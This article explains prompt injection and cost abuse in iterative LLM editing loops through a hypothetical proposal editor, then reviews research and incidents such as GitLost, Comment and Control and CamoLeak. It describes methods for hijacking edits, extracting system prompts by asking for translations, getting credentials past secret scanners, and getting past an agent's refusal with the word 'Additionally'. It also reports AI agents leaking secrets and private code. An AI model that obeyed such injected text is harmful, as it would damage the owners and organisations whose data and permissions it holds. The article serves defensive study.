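# Prompt injection through feedback and cost abuse in iterative LLM editing

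## How an LLM editing loop works and who can attack it

In a refinement loop, a large language model (LLM) repeatedly revises a draft, each time in response to feedback. Feedback is any text or score, from a person or a program, that guides the revision. A round is one pass through the loop, from receiving feedback to returning the revised draft. The service is the application around the model. It stores the drafts, builds the prompts (the text sent to the model) and pays the company that runs the model.

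This arrangement has two security problems. The feedback goes into the prompt, so whoever writes it can try prompt injection, which means writing text that makes the model follow instructions the writer has no authority to give. Every round also costs money, so an attacker can run up the bill on purpose, which security writers call denial of wallet. Either problem can occur without the other. A hostile comment can take over a revision in one cheap round, and thousands of polite requests for a better opening paragraph can use up a budget without any injection.

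### One round of a proposal editor

Suppose small firms write business proposals in a web application. The only request that matters here is "refine draft 123 with this feedback". The owner of draft 123 types "shorten the budget section" and presses a button.

1. The request reaches the service. It carries the draft number, the feedback and, normally, a credential such as a session cookie.
2. The service decides whether to go on. Authentication establishes which account the request comes from. An ownership check, which runs on the server, tests whether this account may perform this action on this particular draft. Both belong before any paid work.
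3. The service loads the current text of draft 123 from its database, along with its record of earlier rounds.
4. It builds the prompt by joining four pieces of text: the system instructions (the developer's standing orders, such as "revise the proposal as requested and return only the proposal"), the draft, the earlier rounds and the new feedback.
5. It sends the prompt to the model provider, and the model returns a revised proposal.
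6. It saves that text as the newest version of draft 123 and shows it to the owner. A careful service first runs output validation, meaning checks by ordinary code or a second model before anyone saves, sees or acts on the revision.
7. The provider adds the call to the service's bill.

Providers measure each call in tokens, which are words or parts of words. They generally charge for tokens in both the prompt and the reply, so the price of a round depends on the length of everything joined together in step 4. Four words of feedback can trigger a charge for processing a thirty-page proposal, while the owner may pay a flat monthly fee or be on a free trial. Denial of wallet depends on one person causing a cost that the firm has to pay.

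"Shorten the budget section" also implies a limit. The edit scope of a piece of feedback is the parts of the draft, and the actions, that it may affect. Here the scope is the wording of one section, which excludes the bank details on the last page and draft 124. A bare version of the seven steps does not enforce the edit scope. The model receives and returns a whole proposal, and a service without output validation saves whatever the model returns.

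### Feedback from people and feedback from models

In the proposal editor, a person writes each piece of feedback, and the loop waits after each round until someone reads the result and asks for more. Any chat assistant works this way when its user answers a draft with "make it warmer". The wait limits cost only weakly, because a script can send the same request far faster than a person can.

Other loops let a model criticise the draft automatically. The idea goes back to Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, who had one model write a draft, comment on its own draft and then revise it in the light of the comment. There was no second model; the same one played every part under different prompts. The revision step was

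$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $p_{\text{refine}}$ the instructions for revising, $x$ the original task, each $y$ a draft, each $fb$ the feedback on it, and the double bar simply means "joined to". Every earlier draft and every earlier comment stays in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues kept them so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. For an attacker the same choice is convenient twice over: feedback from the first round is still in front of the model in the last, and the prompt gets longer each time.

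Across seven tasks, the method improved the scores of OpenAI's models of the day by about 20 percentage points on average. Two of the smaller experiments matter more for security. In one, the researchers varied the feedback ChatGPT received on sentiment reversal, which means rewriting a text so that it expresses the opposite feeling. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. A refinement loop is useful because the model follows feedback, so a service cannot protect itself by making the model ignore it.

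The other experiment measured scores over successive rounds on a task that required sentences containing many given words. The average score rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three revisions. The third revision therefore raised the average by about a quarter as much as the first, and it used a longer prompt. Madaan and colleagues stopped after at most four rounds. The models and exact figures are long obsolete, but the case for capping the number of rounds does not depend on those figures.

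Current products tend to separate the critic from the writer. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a beta feature in which an AI agent produces work and a separate grader checks it against written criteria. The grader explains which criteria failed, the agent revises, and the cycle repeats for three rounds by default and twenty at most. Each evaluation is a separately metered model call, and one in the guide's sample record uses 2,400 input tokens and 350 output tokens. People can also give feedback by sending messages while the agent works or afterwards. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a similar command, /goal. Each time the agent tries to stop, an evaluator model sends the work back, until the agent meets the goal or reaches a turn limit.

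Microsoft offers a shorter version in Researcher, the report-writing agent in its Copilot assistant. With the Critique option, available to customers in Microsoft's early-access programme, an OpenAI GPT model drafts the report and Anthropic's Claude makes a single review pass over it. Because the review doesn't repeat, the number of model calls is easier to predict.

An automatic critic changes the attacker's position because one request can now set off many rounds with nobody watching between them, and the feedback no longer comes from a person the service can identify. Anthropic's grader works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account), which keeps the writing agent's choices from swaying it. But the grader still has to read the draft, so any instructions planted there reach it too, and whatever it then writes goes back to the agent as feedback.

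### Why a comment can act as an order

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they act on. In a parameterised database query, for example, the programmer fixes the command in advance, the user's text goes into a marked slot, and the database engine never runs that text as a command. This largely prevents SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

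LLMs have no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The system instructions, the proposal, the earlier rounds and the new feedback all arrive as one sequence. Developers can label each part, and training can make a model more inclined to respect the labels, but the labels are also text in the sequence, and nothing enforces them. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that the attacker can persuade to misuse its greater privileges.

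That is the right assumption for a service running today, although it is a strong claim about the future and research on defences continues.

OWASP's *Input threats* divides prompt injection into two forms by who supplies the hostile instruction. (OWASP is a nonprofit foundation whose free guidance on application security many auditors treat as a baseline.) In direct prompt injection, the user of the system writes the instruction. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts it in material that the application later inserts into a prompt. The standard example of the indirect form is a job applicant who uses white text on a white page to tell the screening software to invite them for an interview. The recruiter doesn't see the text, but the model processes it along with the rest of the page.

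OWASP notes that direct injection usually harms only the person doing it, because the manipulated answer goes back to them. It makes an exception for systems in which several users share a context. A proposal editor with collaborators is such a system, because if one person manipulates a revision of draft 123, the next person opens the manipulated text.

Whether an instruction is an injection depends on who wrote it and what they are authorized to change. "Delete the pricing table" is ordinary feedback from the owner of the proposal. A reviewer whom the owner invited to correct the spelling has no authority to give that instruction, and the same sentence in a client's attached brief has an even weaker claim to be followed. The model receives identical tokens in all three cases, and only the service can identify who wrote them, provided it kept a record.

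### Who can attack the loop

Five kinds of attacker can reach the proposal editor, and they differ mainly in which part of the prompt they control and whether they can start a round themselves.

An anonymous caller has no account and knows only the web address where the editor sends its requests. If that address does not require authentication, the caller controls the draft number, the feedback and its length, and the number of requests, and pays for none of it. Hiding the button from logged-out visitors does not stop the caller, who sends requests directly to the address without using the page.

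An account holder has a valid login and the right to refine some drafts. They can use feedback on those drafts for direct injection, for instance to extract the system instructions or to use the editor as a free general-purpose chatbot. They can also send as many rounds as the service allows, or change the draft ID in a request from 123 to 124 to try to reach a draft that isn't theirs. Someone with a stolen password or access key can do the same things, and their activity is logged under someone else's account.

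A collaborator is someone the owner has invited to comment on or edit draft 123. Their comments become feedback when the owner asks the model to address them. Because the owner makes the request, a careless service runs the round with the owner's rights even though the collaborator wrote the feedback, an example of the confused deputy problem.

The owner may paste in text that someone else wrote, such as a client brief, a web page or an old proposal. The writer of that text may never have heard of the editor, cannot choose when rounds happen or how many there are, and sees the result only if the owner sends it to them. When the writer is a client, the owner intends to send it, and the client has an obvious motive to hide a line about discounts in the brief. OWASP uses the term stored injection for hostile text that sits in a database or shared document until a later session retrieves it.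 A saved draft can hold such text in the same way.

A compromised tool is a program that the service calls during a round, such as a price lookup, document converter or automatic critic, and that an attacker controls or whose output an attacker controls. It can return hostile prose, which is indirect injection, or well-formed data with the wrong values. OWASP treats the latter as a separate threat, agent message structure manipulation, because it does not require fooling the model with instructions. If the service takes the draft number for the save in step 6 from a tool's reply, and the reply contains 124, the revision overwrites another firm's proposal even if the model works correctly.

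An account holder can combine these positions by inviting a second account of their own as a collaborator. This gives them both channels and, if the service counts requests per account, twice the allowance.

### Where the threats sit in the OWASP lists

The usual names for these failures come from OWASP's ranked lists of common risks. OWASP (2026) published the current list for LLM applications, the 2026 edition, on 3 August. A comparison by Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, shows that the numbering changed considerably from the 2025 edition. "LLM06" meant excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its task needs) in 2025 but now means unbounded consumption, so an identifier without a year is ambiguous.

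| Failure in the proposal editor | OWASP category | 2026 identifier | 2025 identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in a client's brief makes the model cut the price | Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| A revision contains a script, and the next reader's browser runs it | Improper output handling | LLM10 | LLM05 |
| One account requests expensive rounds all night | Unbounded consumption | LLM06 | LLM10 |
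| An account refines draft 124, which belongs to another firm | Broken object-level authorization | Not in the LLM list | Not in the LLM list |

Improper output handling means passing a model's output to another component without enough checking. It often follows a successful injection, since the attacker must get the model to write a malicious script before a browser can run it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 text also covers programs that automatically fetch images or other resources mentioned in a model's output. An attacker who gets an image link into a proposal can use the fetch to leak private text. Unbounded consumption covers denial of wallet, and the new edition emphasizes that attackers can trigger very expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves".

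The ranks are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. Three quarters of the weight came from a vote of practitioners and one quarter from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The list's explanation is that good defences leave fewer clean attacks for public databases to record. That may be right, but a database also misses injections that nobody noticed, and an altered paragraph in a business proposal is easy to overlook.

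Broken object-level authorization comes from OWASP's separate list for application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send each other requests. It means that a service checks who is calling but not whether that caller may access the particular object, here draft 124. OWASP's general list for web applications, in its current 2025 edition, ranks the broader category of broken access control first. The model does not cause this flaw, since the proposal editor would have it even if its button ran a spelling checker, and a model that resisted every injection would still revise the wrong firm's draft on request.

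## How a feedback message takes over a revision

The proposal editor's model has to follow some instructions in feedback to revise a proposal, so the service must decide which instructions the model may follow. A service that summarises web pages can avoid this decision by telling its model to treat every page as information and ignore any instructions in it.

The wording of feedback rarely settles what a model may change. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of write authority, since an instruction describes a goal but doesn't define the edits allowed to reach it. For example, "Shorten the budget section" might or might not allow a new total on the cover page. *HyperEdit* (2025) names two basic constraints on any editing model, following the user's intent and preserving the text the user did not ask to change. These constraints are compatible when the feedback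 is honest, but a model can follow a hostile request perfectly and still damage text that the sender had no right to change.

Edit scope therefore depends on the sender as well as the request. The account's permissions set the outer limit, and each request narrows it.

### One round with two requests

Suppose the owner has invited a subcontractor to work on the budget section only, and the editor lets the subcontractor start revision rounds. In two sentences of feedback, the subcontractor asks first for a shorter budget section and then for a different bank account number on the last page.

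Authentication identifies the subcontractor correctly. The ownership check also passes if it tests only whether the subcontractor may refine draft 123. The service builds the prompt as usual, the model returns a complete proposal with a tighter budget and a new account number, and the service saves it. The owner opens the new version, reads the budget section, likes it and sends the proposal to the client.

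The feedback worked without disguising its request or telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, so a filter that looks for such phrases would find nothing. The request for a new account number is an injection only because the subcontractor's permissions don't cover it, and the service never used those permissions to limit the edit. The legitimate request also helps the attacker because it gives the owner a visible improvement to approve.

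Adding "change only the budget section" to the system instructions may help, but Chen and colleagues object that one model must still propose the change, interpret what it is allowed to do and judge whether the result is safe. They move the last decision into ordinary code. Before any editing starts, their system writes an edit contract that lists the files the model may read and change, the maximum number of changed lines, the exact passages that must be kept and the document version the contract applies to. The code does not save an edit that breaks the contract. For a request to change a paper's title, the reference contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects three passages, including the author's name.

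To test this, Chen and colleagues gave three models 30 small editing tasks on LaTeX documents, twice each, for 180 runs per method. They also planted faults, such as deleting a protected passage, before the save. When the system applied the models' edits without a contract, 132 planted faults ended up in the saved documents, and the models completed the requested edit in 46 runs. With contracts, no planted faults were saved, and the models completed the edit in 151 or 161 runs, depending on the version of the contract system. Git, the standard version-control tool, merged 176 edits without reporting a conflict and let 123 faults through, because it checks whether texts fit together but not who may change what.

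These figures concern accidents and planted faults. Chen and colleagues did not assume an attacker, and one could exploit their design because a language model writes the contract from the instruction itself. Given the subcontractor's feedback, a model that did this faithfully would list the last page among the permitted changes, because the subcontractor asked to change it. A service that expects hostile feedback has to take the outer limit on changes from a source the sender cannot write to, such as the service's own record of permissions.

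### Altering protected text

The new account number could reach the client only because the service let the model's reply replace the whole proposal. If the service had taken only the budget section from the reply and kept the rest of its stored copy, the saved account number would have stayed the same whatever the model wrote. The model could still have read the other pages, which it needs to match the budget to the schedule. Chen and colleagues' contracts list permission to read and permission to write separately.

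This controls where a revision changes the text better than it controls how the meaning changes. The subcontractor could ask for a shorter budget section and specify that the sentence capping expenses be cut. The deletion would fall inside the section and make it shorter, as requested. Exact checks would catch it only if someone had marked the cap as a passage that must survive. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their checks show an edit is factually correct.

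### Revealing hidden instructions and context

Feedback can reveal only what the service has put in the prompt, and only if the model's text goes back to the sender. A refinement loop usually has system instructions in its prompt and returns the model's text to the user who sent the feedback. It also accepts requests to translate, simplify or reformat the draft, and a user can make the same requests about the system instructions.

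Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, show how well such requests can work. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and ordered each model never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then extracted the code from 296 of them. The first request to work was to translate the instructions into French for 116 of these models, and to rewrite them in simpler English, keeping the code exact, for another 67. Editing tasks, which also included localising the instructions, paraphrasing them in other languages and numbering their lines, were the first to work on 239 of the 296 models.

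That share partly reflects the order of the attempts. The agent tried translation first and dropped each model from the queue once it had revealed the code, so nobody knows how many of the 116 would also have revealed it under a different approach. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal a recognisable password. Fifty models did not reveal the code, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, though Serpa and colleagues point out that this shows only that their attempts failed. The other 17 returned errors, for example because they were audio-only, no longer available or behind an age check. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash all revealed the code, so a service that sends routine edits to a smaller model to save money may be using one that leaks more easily.

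Copying a whole system prompt is harder than extracting one code. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that an existing attack recovered prompts less faithfully as they became longer and more structured, and also when the service processed the output before showing it. But an attacker who wants a single discount figure doesn't need the whole prompt.

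OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and connection strings out of it. If the editor's instructions contain only house style, a leak does the firm very little harm.

The rest of the prompt may be more sensitive. If the owner wrote in round two that the firm would accept 15% less, that remark is still in the history when the subcontractor starts round five, and a request to append a summary of all earlier comments could expose it. The reliable remedy is to leave the remark out of the prompt for round five. The subcontractor has no right to read the owner's private remarks, so a model writing for the subcontractor has no need for them.

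### Producing forbidden content

A feedback message can take over a revision if the service puts a general-purpose model behind the feedback box and nobody checks the reply. In a mild case, someone uses the proposal editor to do homework. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2023 study called HouYi, in which researchers attacked 36 commercial AI applications and found 31 vulnerable, including Notion. The consequences included unrestricted use of the underlying model.

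The serious form involves dangerous material, and the editing task itself changes how models behave. Kim, Han and Chang tested this in *HarDBench*, published in April 2026. They had a model write unfinished harmful drafts about explosives, drugs, weapons and cyberattacks, and chose 100 on each subject. Eight models received three kinds of prompt: a direct harmful request, a draft without an editing instruction, and a draft with an instruction to revise it. GPT-4o graded the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, counts only replies graded 5. When human annotators compared pairs of replies, they agreed with the grader 95.6% of the time.

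| Model | Direct request | Draft without editing instruction | Draft with editing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.75% | 23.5% | 96.75% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.25% | 17.75% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 33.5% | 11% | 86.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 37.75% | 37.5% | 96.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 27% | 26.75% | 84.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.25% | 39.25% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.5% | 38.75% | 85.25% |
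| LLaMA3-8B | 24.75% | 30.25% | 80.5% |

The draft alone made little difference to GPT-4o, and five of the eight models did better with it than with the direct request. Gemini-2.5-Pro improved the most, with its rate falling from 62.25% to 17.75%. Adding the editing instruction raised the rate above 80% for every model. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a "completion instinct", meaning that the model focuses on finishing the text well and neglects what the text is for.

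That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Besides polishing, the instruction told the model to supply missing quantities and expand the steps, and the grader took specificity into account. Some of the jump from 23.5% to 96.75% must come from asking for more detail, but the three conditions cannot show how much. The distinction may not matter much for a service, since people routinely ask editors to fill in gaps.

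Filters also did badly. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 85% of the direct requests but only 22% of the drafts with an editing instruction. It flagged 19.25% of the drafts without one, so in this case the filter seems to have missed drafts more because of their format than because of the instruction.

HarDBench measures harmful compliance: a malicious user asks openly, in a single turn, and the model either helps or declines. No third party plants an instruction, and nobody exceeds their rights over a shared document, so 96.75% is not a prompt injection rate. The models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini-2.5-Pro from 2025), so their scores are a poor guide to how late-2026 models would behave. The result is still a good reason to test an editing service with editing requests, because a model that refuses a harmful direct question may still help with a harmful draft.

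### Triggering a tool

To send an email, a language model writes a structured request, which the service's code then carries out. Feedback can therefore trigger a tool only if the service has connected that tool to the revision loop, and the damage depends on whose permissions the code uses.

Feedback can trigger an unauthorized action only if the editor can do more than return text. Suppose the proposal editor has a tool that emails the finished proposal to the client. The subcontractor's page has no "send" button, but the subcontractor's feedback asks the model to shorten the budget section and then send the result. If the tool uses the firm's mailbox and accepts any request from the model, the proposal goes out. If the tool first checks whether the account that started the round is allowed to send proposals, the request fails even when the model follows the feedback.

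OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two of Google's examples of serious AI bugs that follow the same pattern. In one, an injected prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The email attack needs permission to read the mailbox and permission to send, so removing either one stops it. Tools should have stricter limits than text edits because their effects often can't be undone. The owner can restore yesterday's budget section from the version history, but cannot recall a proposal the client has already read.

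### When self-injection harms other people

One objection to treating direct injection as an attack is that it usually harms only the sender, who could have typed the same words into a private draft.

A practical test is therefore whether the sender could have achieved the same result by hand, with the permissions they already have. For a private draft they usually could, provided that the prompt contains nothing the user isn't allowed to see, the tools have no more rights than the user, and the result stays with the user. The objection then holds for security, although the service still pays for the round.

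A prompt injection in a feedback message can give the sender more than they could get by editing the draft by hand. In a shared draft, a subcontractor can use it to change a page they aren't allowed to edit. Even a collaborator who may edit every page gains something if the version history attributes the change to the model, because the owner will probably ask fewer questions about it. If the model has context that is hidden from the sender, the injection can reveal information such as the owner's lowest price. If the model has privileged tools, the sender can use them to act with the firm's authority.

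Published output affects people who were never in the session. Serpa and colleagues recount a 2023 case in which a customer told a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot to agree with everything. The chatbot accepted one dollar for a new Tahoe and called this a "legally binding offer". The customer had manipulated only their own conversation, but the chatbot was speaking for the dealership, and the vendor withdrew the chatbot. A proposal editor that publishes its revisions on a client's page carries a similar risk.

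Vendors' bug bounties, which reward people for reporting security flaws, mostly depend on whether a flaw harms someone other than the attacker. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays nothing for prompt injection that has no security impact on "users other than the attacker". Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems rates an injection as critical if it takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf without that user doing anything, and as important if the victim has to click. An injection that only influences the model's output counts as a content issue. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March for outside text that hijacks a victim's agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, are out of scope. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, for a bounty that covers many companies' models,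 separates attacks that read, write or execute something through an application from those that affect only the model's output.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme that Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks. But its top reward goes to attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and injection is one way to do that, so Google pays for this result even though it excludes the technique itself.

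The companies have differed more over hidden instructions. Microsoft treats extraction of the system prompt as out of scope whatever the prompt contains, while Google (2023) accepted such reports if the extracted text included sensitive information. But Microsoft rates the extraction of another user's confidential input as important. That standard would cover a leak of the owner's lowest price but not of the editor's house style.

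Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies, so the counts are small. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them, while three accepted reports of jailbreaking and eight excluded them. Eight policies accepted reports of authorization flaws, nine accepted reports of data access flaws, and none excluded either. Vendors that rejected AI reports most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact or said that the model was behaving as expected.

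Excluding an attack from a bug bounty is weak evidence that the attack is harmless. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that Google left out jailbreaks partly because they "typically impact a user's own session". Their other reasons are about running a bounty, since duplicates are hard to recognise and the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite. They also acknowledge that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". Cost abuse gets even less attention. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes denial-of-service attacks, and Piao and colleagues found resource consumption in just two policies, only one of which accepted it.

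Saving the subcontractor's new account number can make it a more serious problem. While the number appears only in a reply that the subcontractor alone sees, it is manipulated output, which Microsoft would class as a content issue. Once the service writes it into the owner's proposal, it fits Google's 2023 description of a reportable attack, an injection that the victim cannot see and that changes one of the victim's assets.

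## Comments from other people as feedback

Suppose the owner takes away the subcontractor's right to start revision rounds. The subcontractor can still write comments in the margin of draft 123, and the owner can press a button that tells the model to address all of them. Although the owner now starts every round, the model acts on the subcontractor's words with the owner's permissions, which allow changes to every page.

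This is the confused deputy problem, with the model as the deputy, using permissions that the commenter does not have. Nobody has to steal a password or break into anything. In the proposal editor it happens like this:

1. The subcontractor writes a comment asking for a shorter budget section and a different account number on the last page. The service stores it, because the subcontractor may comment.
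2. Two days later the owner presses the button. Authentication identifies the owner, and the ownership check confirms that the owner may refine draft 123. Both results are correct.
3. The service loads the open comments and joins them to the prompt.
4. The model makes both changes.
5. The service compares the changes with the permissions of the account that started the round. The owner may edit the last page, so the new account number passes.
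6. The service saves the revision, and the version history credits it to the owner.

The permission check in step 5 doesn't catch the subcontractor because it looks up the person who started the round, not the person who wrote the comment. To fix that, the service has to store the author of each comment and limit the resulting edit to what that author could have changed.

This rule can block legitimate corrections. A reviewer who may only correct spelling might notice that the account number really is wrong, and the owner would want the model to fix it. In that case, the owner can read the comment and approve it individually. A harder problem arises when one model call answers ten comments from four people, because no one can tell from the returned text which comment led to which change. Running a separate round for each commenter solves this, but the service pays for more rounds.

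### Comment and Control

Coding agents provide the fullest public record of this problem. On GitHub, programmers keep a project's files in a repository, discuss the project in issues, which are bug reports or requests, and propose changes in pull requests, which have a title, a description and a comment thread. Strangers can usually open an issue on a public repository, so an agent that revises code in response to issues takes feedback from strangers.

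Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, described attacks on three agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. These jobs hold credentials, such as an agent's key for calling its model and a token for working on the repository. In all three attacks, text from an outsider led the agent to reveal credentials.

| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Could maintainers see the instructions? | Where the credentials appeared | Bounty |
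|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Yes | A review comment and the job's log | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | Yes | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden part of an issue | No | A file in the agent's pull request | $500 |

The first two agents started automatically when someone opened a pull request or wrote on an issue. The attacker therefore both supplied the feedback and started the round, while the job ran with the maintainers' credentials and at their expense. Copilot waited until a maintainer assigned the issue to it, but the maintainer saw only a harmless request. Lyons (2026) explains in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that an attacker could clean up afterwards by changing the title back to something like "fix typo", closing the pull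 request and deleting the agent's message.

Copilot had three extra protections, and Guan got past each of them. One removed credentials from the shell where the agent ran commands, but neighbouring processes still held them. Another scanned for text that looked like a credential, so the attack had the agent encode the output first. The third was a firewall that limited outside connections but had to allow GitHub, where the agent normally published its work.

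Many repositories that use these tools were probably not exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs that run on a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository. Maintainers have to override this default to make the secrets available. Guan says that some do, but doesn't estimate how many. The evidence consists of demonstrations rather than known thefts of secrets.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked the one command Guan had used. It also warned in its documentation that people should run the tool only on trusted pull requests. Guan objected that a different command would reach the same data, and recommended giving each agent a short list of permitted tools. Later evidence from a related Anthropic product, Claude Code Action, supports that advice. Microsoft (2026) found that the product could run shell commands in a sandbox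 without credentials, but its file-reading tool worked outside the sandbox and could read the model key. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it.

Google added warnings to the agent's system prompt and left its tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying it could not reproduce the problem. It reopened the report after Guan sent more evidence, then described the exposure as a known limitation of its architecture. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners look for. People who had locked their projects to an older version of a tool might therefore never learn that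 it was vulnerable.

Microsoft began its research after seeing outsiders attempt injection attacks on public repositories, and one attempt closely resembles document editing. Someone opened an issue on a copy of a large open-source documentation project and presented it as a request for "diagnostic telemetry". The issue contained step-by-step instructions for an agent on which page to find and what to add. The agent added an invisible image tag containing a script and opened a pull request with the altered page. If a maintainer had merged it, the script would have stolen session tokens from visitors to the site. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which text worked, so the case shows an agent following hostile feedback but not a successful theft.

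Attackers also post hostile comments in bulk. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments posted to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each hid a command targeting scripts that paste comment text straight into a shell. No language model was involved, but the same posting method would work for prompt injection.

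### The Azure DevOps case

Guan's attackers were strangers to the project. In July 2026, the security company Manifold showed a similar attack by someone with a legitimate but limited account, a position closer to the subcontractor's.

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for managing software projects. An AI coding assistant can connect to it through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that lets a model use another product's functions. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* describes an attack that requires access to only one project. The attacker opens a pull request and puts instructions in a part of the description that the web page does not display. When a colleague asks an assistant to review the pull request, the server passes the full description to the assistant, which has the colleague's permissions in every project the colleague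 can open.

Manifold's proof of concept used this technique to take data from projects the assistant should not have accessed, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026). The reviewer had permission to read those projects, so checking the reviewer's account would have revealed nothing wrong. It is unclear how Microsoft responded or whether anyone has used the technique outside a test.

The UK's environment department, Defra, has identified the same risk. Its *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* lists hidden instructions in work items and the confused deputy problem among the server's main risks, and gives the example of a bug report that contains a command to delete a repository.

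### GitLost

GitHub launched Agentic Workflows in February 2026. A team describes a job in plain language, and an agent based on Claude or Copilot carries it out in GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse legitimate channels.

Levi's *GitLost* reported in July that researchers at Noma Labs had nevertheless led such an agent to publish private files. The attacker needed only to write an issue on a public repository. The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. In it they asked, among other things, what a file in a private repository contained, and the agent posted the contents in a comment underneath.

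The agent refused when the researchers made the request on its own. After trying several variations, they found that it complied if the request began with the word "Additionally". Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma thinks the word made the request look like a continuation of the agent's existing task. That is plausible, but without a success rate it is hard to tell how much difference the word made. An attacker may need less disguise in the proposal editor, because its task is already to do what the comments ask.

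Noma's attack works only if someone starts the workflow after the attacker opens an issue, though Noma said that an attacker could simply open the issue and wait. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) notes that the workflow started when someone assigned the issue, and that by default GitHub lets only people with write access or higher start a workflow. Noma also ran the test on its own repositories, with a workflow that had unusually wide access.

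These conditions make GitLost partly a configuration mistake, but also a clear example of a confused deputy. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* points out that the agent did only what it was authorized to do. Levi, quoted in SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, attributed the danger to a mismatch between the source of the agent's permissions and the source of its inputs. The organisation had granted the permissions, and a stranger had written the input. As in Google's email example, removing either the private access or the public posting would have stopped the leak.

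GitHub did not respond to The Register's questions in early July and had not yet added the documentation warning that Noma suggested, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Forkast reported that GitHub later updated the documentation to describe the risky configuration but issued no CVE, advisory or public statement. In September, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that nobody had reported real exploitation. Cross also recalls that Aikido Security found a related weakness in automated coding jobs at five or more Fortune 500 companies in December 2025.

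In May 2025, fourteen months before GitLost, two researchers used an issue on a public repository to make an agent reveal information from its user's private repositories through GitHub's MCP server. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributed the leak to a combination of private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out, all of which were also present in GitLost.

### What the reader sees and what the model receives

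People write GitHub comments in Markdown, a plain-text format that GitHub displays as a formatted page. Some of the source, such as HTML comments, doesn't appear on that page. If the service sends the source to the model, the model can act on text that the maintainer didn't see when approving the comment.

Hidden text worked this way in the Azure DevOps case, in Guan's attack on Copilot, and in CamoLeak, an attack on Copilot's chat assistant that researchers disclosed in October 2025. In CamoLeak, the assistant followed the hidden instructions with the permissions of whoever was asking it a question, then leaked private code through GitHub's image service (Dataconomy, 2025).

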